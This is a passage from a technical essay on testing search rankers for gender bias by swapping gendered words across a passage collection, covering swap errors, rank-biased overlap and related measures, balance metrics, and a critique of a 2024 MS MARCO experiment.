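Other errors come from the choice of pairs. The list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs "manager" with "manageress" and "poet" with "poetess". Hall Maudslay and colleagues criticize the first pair because "manager" now applies to both sexes, and swapping it treats every manager as a man. *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023), which uses a list of 685 terms, acknowledges that some have several possible counterparts, some have meanings unrelated to gender, and others are debatable inclusions.

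These errors are especially damaging in a search test because the queries stay fixed. Suppose the query is "what does a project manager do" and the swap has changed "manager" to "manageress" throughout the collection. BM25 then matches "manager" only in the few passages that originally said "manageress". The results change drastically, even though BM25 doesn't respond to gender. A query about the weather in Charlotte would have the same problem if the swap treated the city as a woman's name. Testers can guard against this by checking the queries for words on the swap list before they make the swap.

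### Famous people, relatives and non-binary people

Some passages become false even though the swap follows every rule. Qian and colleagues hired crowdworkers to rewrite texts so that a chosen person had a different gender, and in one text Queen Victoria became "King Victor". In one of the biographies Tokpo and Calders used, the children's book *King Bob's New Clothes* became *Queen Lula's New Clothes*.

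Qian and colleagues accept training data that mentions monarchs who never existed, but they warn that their approach may not suit tasks that depend on facts. Search is often such a task. For the query "who discovered radium", changing Marie Curie to Carl Curie makes a correct passage wrong. A neural ranker that associates Marie Curie with radium may score the swapped passage lower, at least partly because the name is wrong, but the drop would look like a response to gender.

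Qian and colleagues suggest recognizing well-known people automatically and leaving them unchanged. In a whole-collection swap, however, Marie Curie would stay a woman while less famous women became men, so passages about her would be ranked against different passages. Removing passages about famous people from both collections would avoid this, but the test would then cover a less typical set of documents.

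Phrases such as "his mother" refer to two people, so it isn't obvious whose gender should change. The crowdworkers changed only Victoria's gender, so King Victor quarrels with his mother and has a husband called Albert. A word list changes everyone's gender, so "her mother" becomes "his father" and "husband" becomes "wife".

Both versions are reasonable, but they test different things. A word list would turn the clinical note about a nine-year-old boy who arrives with his mother into one about a girl who arrives with her father. If the note then moves in the ranking, the cause could be the child's gender or the parent's. Someone testing whether a ranker favors male patients should change only the patient's gender.

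Since the lists cover only two genders, the test cannot show how a ranker treats passages about non-binary people who go by "they". Adding a third collection, with "they" for everyone, would require changing verbs as well as extending the lists, because "he runs" has to become "they run". Turning "they" into "he" or "she" is even harder, because the program must determine whether "they" refers to one person or several. Qian and colleagues put "non-binary" and "underspecified" under a single label, partly because readers often cannot tell which applies.

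### Pregnancy, prostate cancer and other sex-specific subjects

Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that words such as "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no natural counterpart. The swap leaves these words unchanged but changes the gendered words around them, which produces sentences about pregnant men or about women with prostate cancer. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a system in which a language model checks whether swapped sentences are factually and grammatically correct. Its instructions give "The man is pregnant" as an example of a sentence to reject.

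One problem is that swapped text can be implausible. The query "is it safe to eat sushi" has nothing to do with gender, but the results may well include a passage that advises pregnant women to avoid raw fish. After the swap, the passage advises pregnant men to avoid it. A neural ranker may score the swapped passage lower because its wording is unusual, as it might with any unusual wording. The wording can still be accurate, since some transgender men become pregnant. Qian and colleagues kept mismatches between gender and body parts in their data to include transgender people, and they report that such examples were rare.

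The other problem is that a change in the ranking may be correct. The query "prostate cancer symptoms" doesn't mention gender, but the answer mostly concerns men. Some of the original passages will refer to men, and others will describe the symptoms without mentioning anyone. The swap turns the first group into passages about women and leaves the second group unchanged. A good ranker could then move the second group up, and the test would count this against it. A ranker that returned the same list would get a perfect score, perhaps because it ignores gender even where gender matters.

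One less obvious case is a passage that explains how heart attack symptoms differ between women and men. The swap assigns each sex the other's symptoms, so the new text is wrong, even though it is fluent and plausible.

Excluding queries solves part of this problem. The query sets already leave out searches such as "earliest pregnancy symptoms", and a careful annotator would also remove the prostate cancer query. But excluding queries does not help with the sushi query, where only one of the passages is a problem.

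That also requires excluding some passages. Young and Matthews left 22 of their 9,368 patient descriptions without a swapped version because the complaint was tied to one sex, such as pregnancy or a testicular, ovarian, prostate or cervical problem. Each patient was assessed separately, so leaving one out did not affect the rest. In a ranking, however, unswapped pregnancy passages can still change position because the passages they compete with have changed. Removing the pregnancy passages from both collections avoids this.

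Abolghasemi and colleagues relied on the screened query sets and do not mention excluding any passages when they describe the swap. A filter for words such as "pregnant" and "prostate" would catch the clearest cases, but not the heart attack passage. To find passages like that one, someone would have to look at the queries whose results changed most and read the passages that changed rank.

### Word lists or a language model

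A language model can use context, so it should be able to tell a master's degree from the master of a house. Tokpo and Calders trained one to rewrite text with the gender reversed. It left "Bachelor of Science" alone but changed "himself" to "herself" and Mark to Helen.

The improvement over word lists was small. According to a classifier that guesses the gender of a text, their model changed the gender of 99.0% of the biographies, compared with 98.7% for the word list. On a set of online comments, the figures were 76.3% and 75.7%. Qian and colleagues found a clearer advantage when they trained a model on 98,583 human rewrites. Its output differed from what a person had written by about 5 words on average, compared with 8 and 9 words for two rule-based tools.

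However, a language model can also change details unrelated to gender. Tokpo and Calders's model turned one nurse's bachelor's degree into a master's and the book title *Eat This Again* into *Eat That Again*. Such changes hardly matter in training data, but in a search test the nurse's passage may now be a worse answer to a query about bachelor's degrees in nursing, and the researcher would mistakenly attribute any drop in its ranking to gender.

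*Matriarchy Classics* (2026), a project that reverses the genders in classic novels, uses fixed rules on the grounds that they can miss a gendered word but can never alter a genderless one. That is true only if every listed word is gendered wherever it occurs. A rule that changes "bachelor" to "spinster", for example, also turns a Bachelor of Accountancy into a "Spinster of Accountancy". Still, fixed rules make the same mistake each time, and anyone can read the list to see which words the swap treats as gendered.

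The project also gives an idea of how many errors remain after the swap. A reviewer read all of the swapped *The Great Gatsby* and edited about 38 of its 3,407 sentences, or 1.1%. Some of these edits were for subtler problems, such as a mention of cheekbones in a passage about shaving. For *Pride and Prejudice*, the reviewer read only excerpts and edited about 15 of the book's 7,104 sentences. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, too many for anyone to read, and a 1% error rate would leave errors in about 88,000 of them.

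Researchers who use language models for this rewriting usually check the results automatically. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, reverses the gender in short biographies, including names inside email addresses. A second model, Claude Sonnet, judges each rewrite. A program then checks, among other things, that the gender markers have changed and that the new text has between 0.75 and 1.30 times as many words as the original. The researchers discard any rewrite that fails.

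Those limits are too loose for testing a ranker. With Rekabsaz and Schedl's BM25 settings, making an average-length passage 30% longer lowers the factor from 1 to 0.92 for a query word that occurs once, which could be enough to change the passage's rank. Discarding failures is also awkward in a collection, because the tester then has to remove the original passage too.

A model that checks another model's work may overlook the same kinds of mistakes. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses one copy of Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite text and another to check the result for invented statements. The study presents this as an advantage because both copies interpret language in the same way, but it also means the checker may accept the kinds of mistakes the writer tends to make.

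*DeVisE* (2025), which alters details such as age or gender in hospital notes, uses a simpler safeguard. A standard program compares each pair of texts and flags any change outside the intended detail, and a person reviews the flagged changes. The researchers also checked the notes by hand. They found no errors in the demographic replacements, which they had drawn from structured records, but about 5% of the vital signs that a language model had extracted were wrong.

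The same comparison would work for a swapped collection, and it would have revealed the nurse's new degree. It cannot find gendered words that the swap missed, because those words are the same in both versions. Someone has to read a sample of the swapped passages to find them.

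## Scoring the difference between two rankings

For each query, a ranker returns two lists of passages, one from each collection. To compare rankers, the tester has to turn each pair into a number. A change at rank 1 should count for more than a change at rank 10, because more searchers will notice it.

Abolghasemi and colleagues use rank-biased overlap (RBO). Webber, Moffat and Zobel designed it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010) for lists such as search results, which are incomplete and may share only some of their documents.

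### Rank-biased overlap

Take the first $d$ passages of each list and count how many appear in both. Call that number $X_d$. The agreement at depth $d$ is $A_d=X_d/d$, the shared proportion. RBO is a weighted average of the agreement at every depth:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, represents the persistence of a searcher who reads down both lists at once. After each rank, the searcher continues with probability $p$ and stops with probability $1-p$. The chance of stopping at depth $d$ is therefore $(1-p)p^{d-1}$, and RBO is the expected agreement between the two lists down to the depth where the searcher stops.

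Abolghasemi and colleagues set $p$ to 0.9 because they look at the top ten results. With that value, the searcher reads $1/(1-p) = 10$ ranks on average, and the first ten ranks get about 86% of the weight. *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (2013), which uses RBO to compare lists of tags, reports that the first 50 ranks get about 86% of the weight when $p=0.98$, and the first two get 88.6% when $p=0.5$.

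The weights for depths 1 to 10 add up to only 65%. The 86% is larger because a passage in both top tens also counts towards the agreement at every greater depth. Dragnev's *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings* gives a formula for this total weight, by which the top rank alone has about 26%.

RBO does not require judging which passages are relevant, an advantage that *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) points out. This helps with MS MARCO, whose record of relevant passages is incomplete. But it also means that replacing a good answer with an equally good one lowers the score as much as replacing it with a useless one.

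### Lists that stop at ten

The sum in the formula goes on forever, but the lists stop. If the tester adds up only the first ten terms, two identical lists get

$$0.1\times(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^9)=1-0.9^{10}=0.651$$

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) compares rankings of 13 texts using rank-biased overlap (RBO), which it describes as running from 0 to 1. However, its printed formula stops at the thirteenth term, so identical rankings would score 0.945 instead of 1 with the persistence it describes, which works out at about 0.8.

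Webber and colleagues account for the unseen parts of the lists by calculating a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound assumes that these parts have nothing in common, and the upper bound assumes that they match as well as possible. For identical ten-item lists and $p=0.9$, the bounds are 0.856 and 1. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides software that reports both bounds but labels the lower one as the score, so a tester who copied only that number would understate the similarity.

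Most researchers instead report an extrapolated score, which assumes that the agreement at the last visible depth $k$ continues forever:

$$\mathrm{RBO}_{\mathrm{ext}}=A_k\,p^k+(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

With ten results and $p=0.9$, the added term is $0.349\times A_{10}$. Identical lists then get $0.651+0.349=1$, as they should.

Abolghasemi and colleagues do not say which version they used, but their averages are all above 0.95. Neither the bare sum nor the lower bound can be that high with ten-item lists, so they must have extrapolated or compared longer lists.

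Here is what some small changes to a top ten do to the extrapolated score:

| Change | Agreement that falls below 1 | Extrapolated RBO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 2 trade places | $A_1=0$ | $1-0.1\times1=0.900$ |
| Ranks 2 and 3 trade places | $A_2=1/2$ | $1-0.09\times\frac12=0.955$ |
| Ranks 9 and 10 trade places | $A_9=8/9$ | $1-0.043\times\frac19=0.995$ |
| An outsider replaces the tenth passage | $A_{10}=9/10$, and all later depths | $1-(0.039+0.349)\times\frac1{10}=0.961$ |

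When two adjacent passages trade places, the agreement changes at only one depth. If the passages at ranks 2 and 3 trade places, the top two in each list differ by one passage, but the top three are the same set. An exchange further down changes the score less because the weight is smaller and one mismatch is a smaller share of the passages seen so far.

The last row is odd because replacing the tenth passage lowers the score about eight times as much as exchanging the ninth and tenth. Nearly all of the drop from the replacement comes from passages below rank 10, which nobody has looked at. One passage in the top ten differs, and the formula extends that rate of difference to all lower ranks. But the tenth passage may only have swapped places with the eleventh. If the lists otherwise match, the full RBO is 0.996.

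Yordanov (2024), in *On the Extrapolation of Rank-Biased Overlap and the Assumption of Constant Agreement*, calls this a strong assumption because it ignores any trend in the visible part of the lists. A tester can mostly avoid relying on it by retrieving more passages. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) recommends continuing the sum until the weights are close to zero. With $p=0.9$, the weight left after depth 100 is less than 0.0001, and a cross-encoder that re-orders 1,000 passages already produces a long enough list.

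### Averaging over queries

Abolghasemi and colleagues call their final score counterfactually-estimated rank-biased overlap (CRBO). It is the average, over a set of queries $Q$, of the RBO between the original list $R(q,C)$ and the swapped one $R(q,C')$:

$$\mathrm{CRBO}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathrm{RBO}\big(R(q,C),R(q,C')\big)$$

As before, a passage and its swapped version count as the same item.

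The average hides how the changes are distributed. Suppose a ranker gets a CRBO of 0.95. Any of these could be the reason:

- For half the queries, the top two passages trade places, and for the other half nothing changes. The average is $(0.900+1)/2=0.95$.
- For every query, ranks 2 and 3 trade places and so do ranks 9 and 10. Each query scores 0.950.
- For one query in twenty, the top tens have nothing in common, and for the rest nothing changes.

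In QS2, the set of 215 queries on socially sensitive subjects, the last case would involve about 11 queries. It might mean that the ranker responds strongly to gender on a few subjects, or that the swap damaged a few queries, for example by changing "manager" to "manageress". The second case looks more like a weak response to wording in general. Reporting the share of queries with any change, along with the lowest individual scores, lets readers tell these cases apart.

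The score for unrelated rankings does not help much in judging whether 0.95 is high. Dragnev simulated unrelated rankings of the same 1,000 items and found an average RBO of about 0.008 when comparing the first 15 ranks with $p=0.9$. Any ranker that finds roughly the same passages in both collections will score far above that. The score also depends on $p$. Exchanging the top two results always lowers RBO by $1-p$, so the exchange that gives 0.900 here would give 0.98 with $p=0.98$.

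### Tied scores

A ranker can also average an RBO of 0.95 without responding to the swap, if it gives passages equal scores. BM25 does this when two passages have the same length and contain the query's words equally often. Suppose two passages tie for first place in both collections and the software breaks ties at random. They will appear in a different order in the two lists half the time, so the expected RBO is $(0.900+1)/2=0.95$.

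Ties are common in practice. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found ties in 77% of the sets of results submitted to a series of web search evaluations between 2009 and 2014. They then compared 9,256 pairs of rankings that contained ties. The way of handling ties changed the RBO by more than 0.01 in about 12% of the comparisons, and by more than 0.1 in about 4%.

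Many programs break ties by document ID, which solves the problem above by keeping two tied passages in the same order in both lists. This works less well when the passages tie in only one collection. If the swap puts one slightly ahead, the test will record either a full exchange or no change, depending on which passage has the lower ID. Corsi and Urbano advise against breaking ties by ID because it inflates similarity, and against breaking them at random because it adds noise.

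They offer versions of RBO that account for ties. One averages the score over every possible order of the tied passages, which still gives 0.95 in this example. Moffat and colleagues use this average in their software. Another version corrects for the information lost to ties, so a list compared with itself always scores 1. That version seems better for this test, because an unchanged ranking should get a perfect score.

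### Jaccard overlap, Kendall's tau and rank shift

RBO is only one of many ways to compare two lists. Jaccard overlap divides the number of passages in both lists by the number in at least one. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of passages, subtracts the number of pairs whose order differs between the lists from the number whose order is the same, and divides by the total number of pairs. Mean rank shift is the average number of places that a passage moves, up or down. On the same examples, plus a complete reversal of the top ten, they give these results:

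| Change to the top ten | RBO | Jaccard | Kendall's tau | Mean rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 2 trade places | 0.900 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.2 |
| Ranks 2 and 3 trade places | 0.955 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.2 |
| Ranks 9 and 10 trade places | 0.995 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.2 |
| An outsider replaces the tenth | 0.961 | 0.818 | undefined | depends on its new rank |
| The order reverses | 0.512 | 1 | −1 | 5 |

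Jaccard overlap ignores order, so even a complete reversal gets a perfect score. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) lists it among the measures for checking whether a language model's recommendations change when a prompt mentions a different gender or other protected attribute. The paper also lists SERP-K, which gives more weight to items near the top but only checks whether each item appears somewhere in the other list. It therefore also gives 1 for every exchange in the table. Replacing the tenth passage lowers the score to 0.982, and replacing the first lowers it to 0.818.

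Kendall's tau responds to order but treats every rank alike. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and exchanging two neighbors reverses one pair, so tau is $(44-1)/45=0.956$ wherever the exchange happens. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) chose RBO over tau for this reason, and because tau requires both lists to contain the same items. Applying tau to all 1,000 passages that a cross-encoder re-orders would meet that requirement, but those passages form 499,500 pairs, so exchanging the top two would leave tau above 0.99999.

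Mean rank shift also treats all ranks alike. Unlike extrapolated RBO on a top ten, it reflects how far a passage falls, provided the tester knows its new rank. One passage can therefore dominate the result. If the tenth passage slips to rank 11 and the other nine don't move, the average shift for the original ten is 0.1, but if it falls to rank 500, the average is 49.

The size of the shift also depends on the number of candidates. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) built pools of invented job candidates who all had the same name, then replaced that name throughout the pool. The names came from pairs that Americans associate with white and Black people. The average shift was 0.81 places in pools of 10 and 4.15 in pools of 50, about 8% of the pool in both cases. But the top candidate changed in 17% of the small pools and 45.5% of the large ones,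 which would matter more to an employer with one job to fill.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which covers software for screening job applicants, divides the average shift by the length of the shortlist. It also reports a flip rate, the share of candidates who enter or leave the shortlist. The flip rate suits hiring, where the main question is who gets an interview, but like Jaccard overlap, it ignores changes in order within the shortlist.

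### Which gender gained

None of these measures shows which gender gained from a change. Suppose a passage about a man ranks first and one about a woman ranks second, and they trade places after the genders are swapped. The new first passage was about a woman in the original collection and is about a man in the swapped one, so the ranker has put the passage about a man first both times. If the passage about a woman had originally ranked first, the same exchange would mean that the ranker put the passage about a woman first both times. RBO is 0.900 in both cases.

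A signed measure can tell them apart. For each passage $d$, let $g_d$ be 1 if the original text has more female terms than male ones and −1 if it has more male terms. Let $r_d$ be its rank in the original collection and $r'_d$ its rank in the swapped one, and count any rank outside the top ten as 11. For a query $q$, the signed shift is

$$S_q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}g_d\,(r'_d-r_d)$$

The sum covers the $n$ passages that appear in at least one of the two top tens and have more terms of one gender than the other. A positive result means that passages ranked higher, on average, in their female versions, and a negative result means that they ranked higher in their male versions.

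When the top two passages trade places, and no other passage in the lists has gendered terms, the possibilities include:

| Original rank 1 | Original rank 2 | RBO | Signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a man | About a woman | 0.900 | $\frac12[-1\times(2-1)+1\times(1-2)]=-1$ |
| About a woman | About a man | 0.900 | $\frac12[1\times(2-1)-1\times(1-2)]=+1$ |
| About a woman | About a woman | 0.900 | $\frac12[1\times(2-1)+1\times(1-2)]=0$ |

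In the last row, the swap changed the order, but both passages went from female to male, so neither gender gained on the other. The same is true of the pools of job candidates. *Token-Level Diagnostics* notes that everyone in a pool shares a name, so the changes in rank do not measure an advantage for one group.

The factor $g_d$ is needed because some passages change from male to female and others from female to male. Without it, some passages' gains in rank would always cancel others' losses. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, changes one detail of a respondent's profile, such as gender, and likewise gives each difference in the answers a sign based on the direction of the change.

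*Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) also used a signed measure of rank. It ranked academic papers in 34 subject areas, once by ChatGPT's scores and once by scores from the Research Excellence Framework, the United Kingdom's national assessment of university research. Papers with a male first author gained more under ChatGPT's ranking in 23 areas, and papers with a female first author gained more in 11. The difference was statistically significant in 13 areas. The study compared different papers by men and women, so differences between the papers may explain the gap. In a swapped collection, the signed shift instead compares each passage with its own gender-swapped version.

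Abolghasemi and colleagues criticize an older signed measure of a result list's balance because its values have no limit, which makes them hard to compare across queries. Counting every rank outside the top ten as 11 avoids this problem because no passage can then move more than ten places.

The signed shift cannot replace CRBO, because opposite biases can cancel out. A ranker might favor men for queries about chief executives and women for queries about child care. Its average signed shift could then be zero, even though the swap changed every list. When CRBO is well below 1 but the average signed shift is near zero, the tester has reason to look at each subject separately.

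A tester can also apply the same signs to changes in the ranker's scores. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* reports the average change in score alongside the change in rank. Score changes can reveal preferences that don't affect the order. Suppose every candidate passage is about women and the ranker adds the same bonus to each for female wording. The swap removes the bonuses, so all the scores fall, but the order stays the same, with an RBO of 1 and a signed shift of 0.

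Scores are harder to compare between rankers because each ranker has its own scale. Dividing the average score change by the spread of the changes would put them on a common scale, but *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that this exaggerates small, uniform effects. A ranker that lowered the score of every female version by the same tiny amount would get a very large value, even if no passage changed rank.

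## The 2024 experiment on web search passages

Abolghasemi and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to propose a new measure of how balanced a result list is. Near the end, they used the swapped collection to check whether rankers with balanced results are also indifferent to gender. They found that the two properties don't always occur together. BM25 had the least balanced results, but its lists changed least after the swap. However, they changed more than BM25's formula should allow, so something other than a response to gender probably moved some of the passages.

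### Two measures of balance

Most earlier studies used NFaiRR (normalized fairness of retrieval results), which Rekabsaz and colleagues introduced in 2021. It gives each passage a neutrality score. For a passage with $m$ male terms and $f$ female terms, the score is

$$\omega=1-\frac{|m-f|}{m+f}$$

A passage scores 1 if it has equal numbers of male and female terms, or if it has no more than one listed term. It scores 0 if it has two or more listed terms, all of the same gender. A passage with six male terms and two female ones scores 0.5.

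NFaiRR then combines the scores of the top results, with a weight of $w_r=1/\log_2(r+1)$ for rank $r$. The first four ranks have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. The last step divides the total by the best total that a set of background passages could give. Abolghasemi and colleagues used the whole collection as the background. It contains plenty of neutral passages, so the best possible list is entirely neutral and NFaiRR becomes a weighted average:

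$$\mathrm{NFaiRR}=\frac{\sum_r w_r\,\omega_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

NFaiRR scores each passage separately, so a passage about a woman cannot offset one about a man. Abolghasemi and colleagues object to this, using the example query "who is the best football player". A passage about one player will normally refer to only one gender. If passages about male and female players alternate, NFaiRR is 0, the same as for a list with only men.

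Their alternative, TExFAIR (term exposure-based fairness), counts gendered terms over the whole list. To get the male exposure $M$, take the share of each passage's words that are male terms, multiply it by the weight of the passage's rank, and add up the results. The female exposure $F$ works the same way. Then

$$\mathrm{TExFAIR}=1-\frac{|M-F|}{M+F}\times\frac{\sum_{r\in G}w_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $G$ is the set of ranks whose passages contain at least one gendered term.

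Suppose four passages alternate between all-male and all-female, starting with a male one, and a tenth of the words in each are gendered. Then $M=0.1\times(1+0.50)=0.150$ and $F=0.1\times(0.63+0.43)=0.106$. The first fraction is $0.044/0.256=0.17$ and the second is 1, so TExFAIR is 0.83. It is below 1 because the male passages rank slightly higher.

| Four results, from the top | NFaiRR | TExFAIR |
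|---|---|---|
| Male, female, male, female | 0 | 0.83 |
| Male, male, male, male | 0 | 0 |
| Male, then three without gendered terms | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| One "he" in the top passage and no other gendered terms | 1 | 0.61 |

The second fraction in TExFAIR gives credit for passages that mention no gender. Without it, the third list in the table would score 0, as if all four passages were about men. Abolghasemi and colleagues found that leaving out this fraction made the score depend heavily on how many results they included.

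They also considered scoring each passage by its proportion of male and female terms, and counting passages without gendered terms as half male and half female. They rejected this because a passage that mentions one woman's name could then roughly cancel out a passage full of male names and pronouns.

Which measure is better depends on the purpose. TExFAIR suits the football query better, because nobody expects each player's profile to be gender-neutral. NFaiRR suits "how to become CEO" better, because someone might object to any passage that treats the job as a man's, even if the next passage treats it as a woman's. The two measures were only moderately correlated across queries, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.55 depending on the ranker and the query set.

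Older measures disagree too. In *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures*, Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) used each of three measures to sort the 1,765 non-gendered queries of QS1 into four equal groups by how biased BM25's results were. NFaiRR and the signed measures from 2020 agreed fairly well on the most and least biased groups, but on only about half the queries in the middle groups. The scores also changed noticeably when computed with a random part of the word list instead of all of it.

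### Checking balance with human labels

NFaiRR and TExFAIR share a weakness because both rely on word counts. In the clinical note about the boy who arrives with "his mother", the male and female terms cancel out in both measures, although the patient is male.

Mousavian and colleagues tested how well NFaiRR's neutrality scores matched human labels, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. NFaiRR's scores, which are based on word counts, reached 0.39 on MS MARCO passages and 0.27 on *Grep-BiasIR*. The best language models agreed more closely with the human labels. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 0.57 on MS MARCO, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.86 on *Grep-BiasIR*. The comparison is rough because the models also had to distinguish male passages from female ones, which a neutrality score cannot do.

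Using a language model doesn't guarantee better labels, though. The Llama model reached 0.57 when its instructions included one example, but only 0.28 when they included three, which is worse than counting words.

Mousavian and colleagues also proposed a measure that uses labels for whole passages. If $N$, $M$ and $F$ are now the shares of the rank weight that go to neutral, male and female passages, the score is

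$$\mathrm{CWEx}=\alpha N-(1-\alpha)\,|M-F|$$

The setting $\alpha$ determines how much neutral passages count compared with the gap between men and women. They scored BM25 and three cross-encoders of the kinds that Abolghasemi and colleagues used, on 20 queries from each query set, with human labels for the passages. BM25 scored lowest on both sets for all three values of $\alpha$ they tried, so its last place for balance is not only a product of the word lists.

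Their scores for different values of $\alpha$ also make it possible to solve for the two parts of the measure:

| Ranker | Neutral share, QS1 | Average male–female gap, QS1 | Neutral share, QS2 | Average male–female gap, QS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| MiniLM | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| TinyBERT | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

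On QS1, the cross-encoders looked better mostly because they returned more neutral passages. Their gap between men and women was almost as large as BM25's, and TinyBERT's was about the same. On QS2, the set of socially sensitive queries, the cross-encoders returned more neutral passages and had a smaller gap. Each set has only 20 queries, so small differences in this table mean little.

The large share of neutral passages may also explain why earlier studies ranked BM25 so differently. Rekabsaz and Schedl used a signed measure, in which male-leaning and female-leaning queries cancel out. BM25 could return many gendered passages of both kinds and still have a small average lean. NFaiRR penalizes a lean in either direction, so BM25 would then score badly on it.

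### The rankers and how balanced their results were

Abolghasemi and colleagues measured balance for eleven rankers on the MS MARCO passages, using QS1 and QS2. The rankers were BM25, three cross-encoders, five bi-encoders, and two neural models that match words as BM25 does but learn how to weight them. The cross-encoders re-ordered BM25's top 1,000 passages. One used BERT, and the other two used MiniLM and TinyBERT, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

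BM25 had the least balanced top ten results of the eleven rankers on both measures and both query sets. Its differences from the neural rankers were all statistically significant, except for the difference from MiniLM in TExFAIR on QS1. ANCE, a bi-encoder, had the highest TExFAIR on both sets, with 0.773 on QS1 and 0.906 on QS2.

The swap test covered only BM25 and the three cross-encoders. These are their balance scores:

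| Ranker | NFaiRR, QS1 | TExFAIR, QS1 | NFaiRR, QS2 | TExFAIR, QS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.7227 | 0.7475 | 0.8069 | 0.8454 |
| BERT | 0.7790 | 0.7584 | 0.8896 | 0.8807 |
| MiniLM | 0.7702 | 0.7516 | 0.8863 | 0.8865 |
| TinyBERT | 0.7799 | 0.7645 | 0.8848 | 0.8952 |

The differences are larger for NFaiRR than for TExFAIR, especially on QS1, where TinyBERT's NFaiRR is 0.057 higher than BM25's but its TExFAIR is only 0.017 higher. This fits the human labels, which show that the cross-encoders' main advantage on QS1 was a larger number of neutral passages.

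Abolghasemi and colleagues do not explain why they left the bi-encoders out of the swap test. The computation required may have been a reason. They used ready-made indexes of document vectors for the original collection, but the test would have required computing new vectors for 8.8 million swapped passages with each bi-encoder. The omission matters because a bi-encoder can retrieve passages outside BM25's candidates, so the swap could change its lists more.

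### How much the lists changed

Abolghasemi and colleagues report these CRBO scores for the top ten results, with $p=0.9$:

| Ranker | CRBO printed under QS1 | CRBO printed under QS2 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.9733 | 0.9761 |
| BERT | 0.9506 | 0.9735 |
| MiniLM | 0.9597 | 0.9753 |
| TinyBERT | 0.9519 | 0.9714 |

BM25 has the highest RBO in both columns. Exchanging the top two results for a query lowers its RBO by 0.1, so BERT's 0.9506 is equivalent to exchanging the top two passages for about half the queries and changing nothing else. BM25's 0.9733 is equivalent to doing this for about 27% of the queries. In the QS2 column, the equivalent share of queries is between 24% and 29% for all four rankers.

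Abolghasemi and colleagues call the scores of BM25 and the neural rankers "highly comparable", even though their results differ substantially in balance. They add that a neural ranker with more balanced results doesn't necessarily have a higher CRBO. For example, TinyBERT has the highest TExFAIR of the four on both query sets, but MiniLM has a higher CRBO in both columns. They conclude that a ranker's bias towards a gender is separate from the bias of the results it returns.

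The data support that conclusion, but they cover only four rankers, three of which are similar. One counterexample is enough to show that balance and CRBO need not go together, but testing whether they usually do would require many more rankers.

Abolghasemi and colleagues also caution that the neural rankers' results might be more balanced partly because these rankers respond to gender. For example, scoring female wording higher would make results that are mostly about men more balanced. The human labels point to another possible cause, at least on QS1, since a ranker can improve its NFaiRR by returning more passages that mention no gender. Neither set of figures shows how much each cause contributed.

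The paper gives no confidence intervals for CRBO, so it is unclear which differences would hold up with other queries. For a rough estimate, suppose that each query's list either stays the same or has its top two passages exchanged, independently for each ranker. The difference between BM25 and MiniLM in the QS2 column is 0.0008. Its standard error, the typical error due to the choice of queries, would be about 0.004 for 215 queries and 0.0014 for 1,765, so the difference is smaller than the error in either case.

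BM25 leads MiniLM by 0.0136 in the QS1 column. On the same assumption, this lead is about nine standard errors with 1,765 queries and three with 215, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the changes may instead come from a few queries whose two lists have nothing in common, in which case the lead is only about two standard errors with 1,765 queries and less than one with 215. Telling these cases apart would require the scores of individual queries, but the paper reports only averages.

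### Which scores belong to which query set

The table of CRBO scores repeats the balance scores for comparison but puts them under the wrong headings. For example, BM25's TExFAIR is 0.7475 on QS1 and 0.8454 on QS2 in the paper's main results, but the CRBO table reverses the two values. The other rankers' scores are also reversed.

The headings in the main results are almost certainly correct. Mousavian and colleagues got a mean reciprocal rank of 0.1542 on QS1 and 0.0937 on QS2 with BM25. Abolghasemi and colleagues report 0.1544 and 0.0937. It also makes sense that QS1 has the less balanced results, because Rekabsaz and Schedl built it from queries whose results contained many gendered words.

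The mistake in the CRBO table has two simple explanations. If someone copied the balance scores into the wrong halves, the CRBO scores are under the right headings. If someone switched the headings, the CRBO scores are also the wrong way round.

The copying explanation seems more likely because the table contains another copying error. It lists BERT's TExFAIR as 0.7629, but in the main results BERT scores 0.7584, and 0.7629 is the score of uniCOIL, one of the two neural word-matching models.

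The CRBO scores also fit the printed headings slightly better. Results for QS2 contain more neutral passages, and the swap does not change passages without gendered terms, so the lists for QS2 should change less, as they do in the table. This is only suggestive, because rankers may respond more strongly to gender on subjects such as careers and child care, which are common in QS2.

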